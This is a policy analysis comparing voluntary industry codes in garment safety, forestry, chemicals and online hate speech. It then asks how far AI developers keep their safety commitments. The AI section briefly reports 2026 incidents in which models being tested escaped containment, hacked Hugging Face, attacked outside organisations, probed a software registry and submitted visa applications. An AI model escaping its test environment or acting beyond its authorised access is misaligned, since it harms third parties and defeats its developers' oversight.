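The same trade-off appeared when unsafe factories shut. The Alliance paid workers up to two months' wages from its own fund, often starting within days. The Accord insisted that the factory owner pay, and pay more, so unions had to negotiate each case. Of eight factories that had shut under the Accord, one had paid its workers everything they were due, three had paid part, and four cases were unresolved. Some trade unionists who had signed the Accord told Donaghey and Reinecke they were happier with the Alliance's speed.

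The unions hoped that slow negotiation would teach workers to defend themselves after the foreigners left. It is unclear how well this worked. When Rana Plaza collapsed, only 65 of the roughly 1,500 factories later covered by the Accord had a registered union, and by 2017 fewer than half of the workers surveyed had heard of the Accord.

The Accord outlasted the Alliance. More than 190 brands renewed their commitment to the Accord in 2018, the year the Alliance shut down. In 2020 a new Bangladeshi body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's local staff and inspections, according to International Accord's *RSC*. Having unions as parties may have helped, because unions have a reason to ask for renewal after press coverage fades. But this is only one case, and the Alliance's brands had planned for only five years from the start.

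### Enforcement by companies alone

The strongest causal evidence from Bangladesh concerns the Alliance's code, which unions did not help write. In 2017 and 2018 the economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomised trial with the Alliance, which she describes in *Improving labour standards*, published by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation. Bangladeshi law requires factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many committees did little. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 factories to immediately start a six-month programme in which the Alliance monitored their committees and gave them some training, and another 43 to wait 11 months.

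Monitoring raised the share of committees that carried out a legally required risk assessment from 15% to 56%, and made workers roughly 9% to 18% more likely to be wearing the protective equipment their jobs called for. There was no sign of lower productivity, employment or wages, although the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on productivity.

Only the better-managed factories improved, so pressure did little for firms that couldn't organise a response to it. When the intensive monitoring stopped, factories kept up the improvements that were easy to observe, but some of the less visible improvements faded slightly. AI developers might similarly keep publishing reports after they stop running tests that are harder to observe.

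The trial shows that companies can raise compliance with a code that had no outside authors if they check on their suppliers and the suppliers want to keep the companies' business. It doesn't compare company enforcement with union enforcement.

### Forests: a rival that pulled the industry's code upward

Forestry has two older codes. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Its members are divided into environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so timber companies can't pass a standard by themselves. Independent certifiers inspect each forest, and owners whose forests pass may put the FSC's label on their wood.

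The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, launched its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) soon afterwards. At first, companies only reported on their own progress. Independent certification became an option in 1998, and over the next decade the SFI gained a product label, a board with seats for conservationists, and formal independence from the trade association.

The timing suggests that the FSC pushed the industry to tighten its code. In 1999 the retailer Home Depot, a target of environmental protests, promised to favour certified wood, and a scheme in which companies assessed their own compliance was unlikely to satisfy it. Christine Overdevest, in *Comparing Forest Certification Schemes* (2010), argues that repeated public comparison of the schemes ratcheted up the industry's standards. Donaghey and Reinecke saw the same levelling up in Bangladesh.

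However, the SFI also gave timber companies a better alternative to joining the FSC. Landowners who thought the FSC too strict could now get a respectable label from the SFI, which has certified considerably more North American forest than the FSC has. Campaigners therefore got a stricter industry code, but probably fewer companies signed up to the campaigners' own code as a result.

The effect on forests is much less clear. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) found no significant effect of FSC certification on deforestation in Mexico, while Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) estimated that it reduced deforestation in Indonesia. Neither study includes the SFI, so they can't show whether the code written with outside groups protects forests better than the industry's code.

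### Chemicals: a code without sanctions, then with inspectors

The American chemical industry wrote its own codes of conduct under a programme called Responsible Care. Its trade association adopted the programme in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was falling and people still remembered the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. A panel of outsiders advised on the codes, but the association issued and controlled them.

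Every member of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, most of which specified actions rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a programme to save office paper might have satisfied it. Members graded their own progress once a year. The association had never expelled a member for failing to comply, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

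#### Members' pollution

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this changed anything. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox weighted 246 of these chemicals by how dangerous each was. They calculated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and line of business, and scored each firm by how far its factories were above or below that level.

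The companies that joined were larger, better known and more polluting for their sector than those that stayed out. From 1990 to 1996, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, though this method can estimate the programme's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during those years. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that membership did no good than that it did harm.

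Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in the same period, but this does not prove that the code worked. Firms outside the programme sped up their reductions after 1990, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that hadn't joined.

Responsible Care seemed to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A code can evidently make criticism less damaging without reducing the pollution that prompted it.

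The record on accidents is better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Comparing members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would make the programme worthwhile. An explosion harms a company's own staff and plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people, so it would make sense for firms to take the safety advice more seriously than the pollution advice.

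#### After certification became mandatory

The industry answered its critics by adding outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a defender of the programme citing a modernised management system and a new security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an outside auditor.

Inspection alone does not appear to have improved results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents, but serious accidents are so rare that the study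 could easily have missed a small benefit.

The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing modest goals. The external audit in the Joint Commitment has the same weakness. The engineers in Bangladesh, by contrast, looked for locked gates and cracked columns and judged them against a building code that the factory owner had not written.

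Self-policing also seems to help mainly companies that already have good compliance records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied factories that had promised the US Environmental Protection Agency to look for and report their own violations in return for lower penalties. Accidental and other abnormal toxic releases fell at factories with clean records, but there was no evidence of a fall at those with a history of violations.

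### Hate speech: outsiders as testers

In May 2016 the European Commission agreed on a code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. The companies promised to review most valid reports of it within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. Two digital-rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, protested that the Commission had shut civil society out of the negotiations.

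The Commission then recruited other civil-society organisations and a few public bodies to test the result. For several weeks at a time, they reported posts they considered illegal and recorded what the platforms did. The Commission published seven rounds of results.

| Published | Posts reported | Reports assessed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
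| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

The removal rate more than doubled within about a year of the first test, under a code that campaigners hadn't drafted. The testing probably helped, because the first round embarrassed the companies and the Commission threatened to legislate if they didn't improve. But in 2017 Germany was also passing a law that would fine platforms up to €50 million for failing to remove illegal posts. Nobody measured removals at similar platforms that faced the German law but not the monitoring, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

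The removal rate fell by eight percentage points between 2020 and 2021, even though the code and the testing continued. Publicity seems to affect companies less after they have been through it a few times. The companies were still doing what they had agreed to do, since they assessed more than half of the reports within a day in every round but the first. Measuring compliance alone would therefore have missed the decline in removals.

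The removal rate is a limited measure in other ways. The testers chose which posts to report, and the mix of organisations, countries and platforms changed from round to round. Some testers used special channels for trusted reporters, so ordinary users' reports may have led to removal less often. No court decided whether the posts were illegal. A platform that deleted everything anyone complained about, as digital-rights groups feared, would have scored 100%. Anti-racism groups and free-speech groups, both part of civil society, could therefore disagree about whether a rising removal rate meant the code was working.

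Testing of this kind suits promises that outsiders can check from their own computers. A charity could ask a public chatbot a thousand dangerous questions and count how many it answers, but this would not show whether the developer had secured its model weights or tested a model before using it internally.

### MSI Integrity's verdict on shared governance

The Accord and the FSC are multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and outside groups share in governing a code. MSI Integrity, an American non-profit that had spent a decade studying such initiatives, reviewed 40 international ones in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) and concluded that they had failed to hold companies to account for abuses or to provide victims with a remedy. It considered them useful for dialogue and learning, but said governments shouldn't treat them as a substitute for regulation.

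MSI Integrity objected partly to which outsiders took part. Only 13% of the 40 initiatives had affected people, such as workers or local residents, on their governing bodies. Professional campaigners generally spoke for them instead. MSI Integrity preferred agreements in which workers themselves negotiate enforceable terms, and the Accord comes much closer to that than most of the 40 initiatives do.

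MSI Integrity found little evidence that giving campaigners seats had improved these initiatives. People who run them can reasonably reply that the review mostly examined how the initiatives were designed and what they had published about their effects, and that a lack of good evidence that a scheme works isn't evidence that it fails. They can also point out that many initiatives operate in countries where the government doesn't enforce its own labour laws, so the realistic alternative may be no oversight at all. These are reasons to have an initiative, but they don't show that including campaigners improved one.

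### Authorship, inspection, money and legal force

| Code | Outside co-authors | Outside checks | Cost of failing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Yes | Yes | Factories lose buyers; brands face arbitration | 75% of hazards reported fixed by early 2017 |
| Alliance | No | Yes | Factories lose buyers | 75% of hazards reported fixed by early 2017 |
| FSC | Yes | Yes | Loss of the label | Mixed evidence on deforestation |
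| Responsible Care before 2005 | Advice only | No | None in practice | No gain on pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Advice only | Yes, of management systems | Loss of certification | No detectable further gain |
| EU hate-speech code | No | Yes, by civil society | Bad publicity, threat of a law | Removals rose from 28% to 72%, then fell |

Co-authorship was not closely linked to better results. The Alliance matched the Accord without it, and the hate-speech code improved without it. Inspection was more closely linked to results, but the chemical industry added inspectors with no measurable effect. In these cases, codes seem to work best when companies are inspected against a standard they can't set themselves and face serious consequences for failing. Andrew King reached a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck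 School of Business. He found that effective industry codes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and need a clear and impartial evaluation of who is complying. The conclusion drawn here from these cases is a judgement, not a statistical finding, because there are so few codes and they differ in so many ways.

Money matters mainly because inspections and repairs are expensive. The Accord spent about $11 million a year and employed about 94 engineers and other staff. Anner credits that budget for part of its success, along with the unions' role, the binding terms and the publication of results. The Alliance also had wealthy members, which may be one reason it kept pace with the Accord. A volunteer group with a right to inspect AI developers but no budget for specialists would accomplish much less.

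Legal force had a narrower effect than its supporters sometimes suggest. It gave the unions a way to make a reluctant brand pay, but factory owners made repairs under both codes because they feared losing customers. AI usually has no equivalent of the brands. A developer that signs a commitment has to do the work itself, like the factory owner, but no powerful buyer has promised to leave if it fails. Governments and large corporate customers could make that promise in their purchasing contracts.

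Outside authors may still matter indirectly, because somebody has to ask for the inspectors and the penalties. The unions insisted on arbitration, which no company had offered before and which Gap and Walmart rejected. But the brands that accepted it did so in the weeks after more than a thousand people had died, and they had ignored much the same text a year earlier.

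## How far AI developers have kept their commitments

No one has inspected AI developers' compliance with their commitments the way engineers inspected Bangladesh's garment factories. Most of the evidence comes from documents that developers publish about themselves, and much of the rest comes from incidents. The evidence is fullest for the White House commitments of 2023, the oldest of the main texts.

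### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more (including IBM and Nvidia) that September, and Apple in July 2024.

The commitments don't define what counts as keeping them, so the researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own wording. The promise on red-teaming became three indicators: whether a company attacks its own models, whether outsiders do, and whether the attacks cover the risks named in the text. For each indicator, a company got a point if the researchers found evidence of compliance that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count.

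Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements partly on the ambiguous wording of the commitments. That ambiguity can also leave companies unsure whether they have kept a commitment.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and the average was about 53%.

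Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none scored more than two-thirds. (The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but these scores can't average more than 20.8%, so 17% must be the right figure.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let a US government institute test their models. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they presumably want to advertise anyway.

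The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images. But half of the companies got full marks even though they made no models that produce either. Leaving those companies out of that commitment would lower the overall average to about 50%.

#### What published documents can't show

A company may have missed a point only because it didn't disclose what it had done. Only one of the eight commitments requires companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights.

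A point can also overstate what a company did. The researchers relied on what companies wrote about themselves, and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other actions undermined it. For example, Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

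The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, since a company that already red-teamed its models got the same points as one that started because it signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to explain what they did differently as a result.

A company could score well without having its models under control. In July 2026 OpenAI, the top scorer, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. None of the 30 indicators measured whether a company could contain a model during testing, because the 2023 commitments didn't specifically cover it.

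#### Large differences under one text

All 16 companies signed nearly the same text, so the 70-point gap between OpenAI's and Apple's scores can't be due to who drafted it. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Comparing compliance between texts could therefore be misleading. Suppose a convenor had invited campaigners to help write another set of commitments, and only the forum's six members had signed it. If those companies behaved as before, the new text would have a compliance score of 74%, compared with 53% for the old one. The campaigners would seem to have raised compliance by 21 percentage points, even though they had no effect.

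### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The main promise in the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, is easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own days before the Seoul summit. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, shortly before the deadline.

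About ten of the original sixteen signatories met the deadline, if xAI's draft safety framework counts. xAI released the draft during the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai were among those that had published nothing comparable. A later edition of METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered twelve companies, including Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen.

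The deadline seems to have affected when several companies published their frameworks, since five did so within days of one another. But each company decided how much its framework would require.

Some frameworks have since become weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It also removed persuasion from the severe risks its framework tracks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if others carried on.

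Neither company clearly broke the Seoul commitments by doing this, because signatories may revise their approach if they publish their reasons. A developer could therefore promise a little less each year and still comply.

Both companies gave competition as a reason, and having campaigners help draft the Seoul text probably wouldn't have solved that problem. Campaigners could have asked for a rule against weakening a framework, but a developer that feared falling behind might then have refused to sign or written a weaker framework from the start.

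#### Point VIII

Apparently no one has published an assessment of whether the signatories keep point VIII, which commits them to explain how, "if at all," they involve outsiders. Public examples suggest that practice varies. Anthropic's October 2024 framework provided for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company was following its main procedures. This explains fairly fully how outsiders are involved in checking adherence, although an auditor chosen by the company is not an outside representative.

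Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro was less satisfactory. The company released the model in March 2025, published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, and did not at first name any government body that had tested it. Point VIII does not specify when the explanation is due or how detailed it should be, so it is hard to tell whether Google broke the commitment.

### The European code since signature

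The European Commission can require signatories to the European code to answer its questions. It has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code itself.

The Commission used its new powers within the month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that it had sent questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It wanted to know:

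- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

Companies must answer such requests. If a company doesn't, the Commission can ask again and then fine it for failing to reply. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order a company to take particular measures, and fine it up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

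#### Training data

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but according to Euractiv, many had published only a cursory one or none. Some had not answered the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

This is some of the clearest evidence of non-compliance by AI developers, and it concerns a legal duty rather than a voluntary promise. Developers had also opposed the code's copyright measures more strongly than any others. A legal duty alone evidently doesn't make developers comply when they object to it and nobody has begun to enforce it.

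#### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code's safety chapter gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face hack.

OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, which independent security researchers made public in September. The researchers found that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident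 de sécurité*). OpenAI also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke the rules, because the EU AI Act leaves room for argument about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty narrowly and reporting only the worst cases. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The five-day deadline doesn't help much if the company decides for itself which incidents it must report.

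#### The planned investigations

An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both developers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Because the AI Office has the expertise to assess such disclosures, its judgement is a reason for caution about any score based on what companies choose to publish.

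In early December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible legal defence because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission might answer that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

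None of this shows whether developers kept the clause on external evaluation before release, which outside groups cared about most. The Commission has asked about evaluators' access, but the answers aren't public. It is also unclear who counts as a qualified evaluator, which matters because the code exempts companies that can't find one. The AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

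### The Joint Commitment's first deadlines

The Joint Commitment contained no dates when the companies signed it in September 2026. The companies agreed on some in early December, at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
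|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

They apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. None of the deadlines had passed by 6 December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies would keep them.

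The dates make the commitment much easier to check. If Meta has no external auditor on 1 January, it will have broken the commitment, whereas in September it could have replied that it was still looking. But the companies could meet every deadline without making a model any safer. They have no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, and they only "aim" to hold the board meeting. The January standards are internal, so outsiders may never see them.

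No outside representative is known to have taken part in setting the dates. A government can evidently make a vague text more precise without campaigners' help, at least when recent incidents have embarrassed the companies. One such incident led to the task force's first action in October. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

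The deadlines remain voluntary, which some people regard as a strength. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. It would be good evidence for this view if the companies hired serious auditors and published the auditors' findings, and evidence against it if they signed contracts on 30 December and had no findings by the summer.

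### The AI texts side by side

The table below compares the main AI texts and the Safety by Design principles, which Thorn helped to write. The precision ratings are judgements of how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken a commitment in the text.

| Text | Outside participation in drafting | Precision | Monitoring | Legal backing | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
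| White House, 2023 | None on record | Low | None | None | Average score of 53%, from companies' own documents |
| Safety by Design, 2024 | Two non-profits were co-authors | Medium | Companies report on themselves | None for the principles, though abuse material is illegal | Mostly annual reports, with no independent check |
| Seoul, 2024 | None on record | High on publishing a framework, low on its contents | None built in | None | About ten of sixteen frameworks on time; some later weakened |
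| European code, 2025 | Hundreds of organisations commented | High | AI Office | AI Act | Disputed incident reporting; formal investigations possible |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | None on record | Low, then higher once it had dates | Auditors whom the companies hire; a federal task force | None | No deadline has passed |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Researchers attended; four groups signed | Medium | None yet | Depends on national standards | Too recent |
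| Dumfries House, 2026 | Unclear | Very low | None | None | Too recent |

This table shows no sign that developers keep commitments better when outsiders helped write them. But for several reasons, the table might not show an effect even if it were large.

The European code has the widest participation, the highest precision, the strongest monitoring and the only firm legal backing. If signatories keep it unusually well, any of the four could be the reason. Safety by Design is the only other text that outsiders clearly helped to write. Developers had little reason to resist it, so good compliance there would be weak evidence that they would keep a promise that could delay a profitable release.

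The last column also measures something different for each text. A company can do well on the White House text by publishing the right documents, and on the Seoul text by meeting a deadline. Neither result can be converted into a rate of compliance with the European code.

A more serious problem is that monitoring uncovers breaches. OpenAI's silence about RubyGems counts against it in Europe because European law imposes a duty to report and an office can confirm whether a report arrived. The White House text had neither, so a similar silence in 2024 would probably have gone unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose developers break 20% of the promises in an unmonitored text and 10% of those in a monitored one. If outsiders discover 10% of the breaches of the unmonitored text and 80% of the breaches of the monitored one, the public record will show breach rates of 2% and 8%, so the monitored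 text will appear to be broken four times as often when it is actually broken half as often.

Campaigners often ask for monitoring. If they get it, the commitments they helped to write will tend to produce more scandals.

### Comparing a company with itself

A better study would compare how the same company treats similar promises in two texts, only one of which outsiders helped to draft. How careful the company is in general couldn't explain a difference between the two, so this design would remove most of the selection effect.

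Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed both the White House commitments, which include a general promise to protect children, and Safety by Design, a set of child safety commitments that Thorn helped to write. One action can fulfil both promises, so it is impossible to say which one led to the action. For example, Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for the White House promise to protect children partly because Meta worked with Thorn.

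External checks are a more promising comparison, because the European code calls for external evaluators to test a model before release, while the Joint Commitment calls for auditors to check a company's controls. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed both. From January, researchers could compare how much access each company gave the evaluators and the auditors, how long it gave them, and whether it acted on their findings. But only the European commitment is backed by law, so legal backing could explain any difference just as well as outside participation in the drafting.

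Comparing clauses within the European code would avoid that problem, because the same law backs all of them. The published drafts show which provisions changed after comments and, in a few cases, who asked for the change. Researchers could compare a clause that outside groups pushed for with one they did not try to change, and measure how much each company's conduct changed after it signed.

Suppose a company had outsiders test 40% of its major models before it signed the code and 70% afterwards, a rise of 30 points. Over the same period, the share of requirements it met in a clause that no outsider had influenced rose from 60% to 80%, a rise of 20 points. The 10-point difference would be a rough estimate of what outside involvement in drafting added. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a new chief executive or fear of the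 Commission.

Comparing how well a company keeps different clauses doesn't account for other differences between those clauses. Outside groups tend to push for the promises that developers like least, which may be harder to keep whoever wrote them. The Commission may also enforce some clauses more strictly than others. Researchers would therefore need to compare pairs of clauses that are about equally burdensome for a company and that the AI Office checks equally closely, and repeat the comparison across many of the two dozen or so signatories.

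Much of the necessary information may soon exist, because the Commission has asked developers about evaluators' access and how they handle outside recommendations. The Commission could let independent researchers study the answers in confidence, or publish anonymised results for each clause. Developers would also have to supply figures from before they signed, which they may not have kept.

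## Criticism, walk-outs and legal disputes after drafting

A convenor might invite campaigners to help with the drafting simply to avoid a fight later. The reasoning is easy to follow:

1. (Grievance) Critics attack a text mainly because nobody consulted them about it.
2. (Remedy) Letting them help to write it removes that grievance.
3. (Peace) So a convenor who includes critics will face less criticism and fewer disputes.

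(Grievance) may well be false, because a campaigner who thinks a text is too weak will still think so after six months of meetings unless somebody strengthens it. The best test comes from US federal agencies that asked companies and campaigners to write regulations together.

### Regulations written by the people they affect

A US agency normally makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version. People harmed by the regulation can challenge it in court. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes the aim as a draft that all of them can accept. The agency usually publishes that draft as its proposal, then follows the normal process. Congress endorsed the method in 1990, and supporters promised faster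 regulations and fewer lawsuits.

Regulations are compulsory, so they are only an analogy for voluntary commitments, but lawsuits against them are a form of criticism that researchers can count. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined all 35 regulations that federal agencies had completed through negotiated rulemaking by the end of 1996. It concentrated on twelve from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the method most.

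| | Negotiated EPA rules | Other EPA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to complete | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Median time to complete | 777 days | 872 days |
| Share challenged in court | 50% (6 of 12) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

The apparent saving of about three months probably comes from timing the two groups of rules from different starting points. Coglianese timed negotiated rules from when the agency publicly announced a committee, but the figures for other rules start earlier, when the agency entered them in its internal system. For four rules with figures on both measures, starting from the announcement shortened the average by more than four months.

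No study supported the claim, which officials and scholars had repeated for years, that 80% of EPA regulations ended up in court. The number came from speeches by a former head of the agency. A government review then claimed that negotiation had cut the rate to 20%.

The figures cover only twelve rules, so they don't show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If each rule had a 35% chance of being challenged in court, there would be about a one in five chance of six or more challenges. But if negotiation had cut the risk to 20%, the chance of seeing that many would be only about 2%.

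The EPA also chose which rules to negotiate and presumably preferred those on which agreement seemed possible, which should have made negotiation look better than it was. The negotiated rules weren't unusually important, either. A third of them counted as major, compared with 29% of the rules in the study that the duration figures came from.

#### Who went to court

Some of the lawsuits came from people who were not on the committee. In talks on coatings for wood furniture, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other dangerous chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some as "of potential concern". This part of the agreement disadvantaged companies that were not in the talks, and three chemical trade associations that had also taken no part then challenged the list.

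A similar dispute followed less formal talks in 1991 about a power station near the Grand Canyon. Environmental groups and the station's owners settled on pollution limits and reportedly agreed not to challenge a rule that reflected their compromise. They kept to this, but five irrigation districts that bought the station's electricity challenged the rule.

Participants also sued. An asbestos industry association signed a limited statement of consensus on asbestos in schools, then challenged the resulting rule and lost. The chemical industry went to court over a rule on leaking equipment and won changes to the clause on compressors, which it had overlooked during the talks. An EPA official told Coglianese that he had noticed the oversight at the time.

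Negotiation also created new disputes over what the parties had agreed. After talks on cleaner petrol, the American Petroleum Institute complained that certain limits on nitrogen oxides broke the agreement. The EPA replied that the committee had never dealt with those limits. This is one reason Coglianese thinks formal negotiation can add to potential conflicts instead of reducing them.

#### Harter's reply

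Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had treated an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. With his corrections, Harter calculated that negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%. He added that none of the rules challenged in court had matched what the committee agreed. Freeman and Langbein (2000) summarise his case in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, rejected all of these arguments and accused Harter of disregarding basic standards of empirical research.

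For a convenor who wants to avoid conflict, the argument about lawsuits matters much more than the one about dates. A participant who sues because the agency changed the agreed text is defending the agreement. This may be why an association of water suppliers objected to a monitoring procedure that the EPA had added after publishing its proposal. It doesn't explain the wood furniture dispute, where the trade associations attacked a list that the committee itself had agreed to.

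Even where Harter's point is right, it gives a convenor of AI commitments a reason for caution. Campaigners who spent months agreeing on a clause will probably be angrier if a government or developer then weakens it than if they had never seen the clause.

### Satisfied participants and the people nobody interviewed

Participants liked negotiated rulemaking, regardless of its effect on litigation. Freeman and Langbein report a study in which Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 people who had helped to negotiate EPA rules. Their overall ratings averaged 2.1 on a scale from −5 to +5, and 79% were positive. They were also more satisfied than people involved in six comparable rules that the EPA made in the ordinary way. The difference remained after allowing for the type of rule and how much each person's organisation gained from it.

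Participants in the negotiations seem to have particularly valued what they learned. Of these participants, 62% said they had gained technical knowledge, a better grasp of the issue or an understanding of other parties' positions, compared with 17% in ordinary rulemaking. But Kerwin and Langbein found that negotiated and ordinary rules ended up in court about equally often.

These results are compatible, because someone can enjoy a process, learn from it and still sue over the outcome. The deadline for challenging an EPA rule is also often only a few weeks or months away, so organisations sometimes sue just to avoid losing the chance while they go on talking to the agency. Only two of the six challenges that Coglianese found had been decided by a panel of judges.

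Satisfaction also varied between groups. Among environmental representatives, 41% thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of those from business in general. The gap was much the same in ordinary rulemaking, so negotiation didn't create it. But *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (Langbein, 2002) found that although negotiation seems more responsive to those involved, its outcomes may be more unequal.

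A bigger problem for the peace argument is that the interviews covered only people who took part in making the rules. Freeman and Langbein describe greater legitimacy as the main benefit of negotiation, and define it as how acceptable a rule is to the people who helped develop it. That definition excludes the irrigation districts near the Grand Canyon. An AI convenor who surveyed only the groups in the room could get equally favorable results and then face a hostile press conference from groups that were left out.

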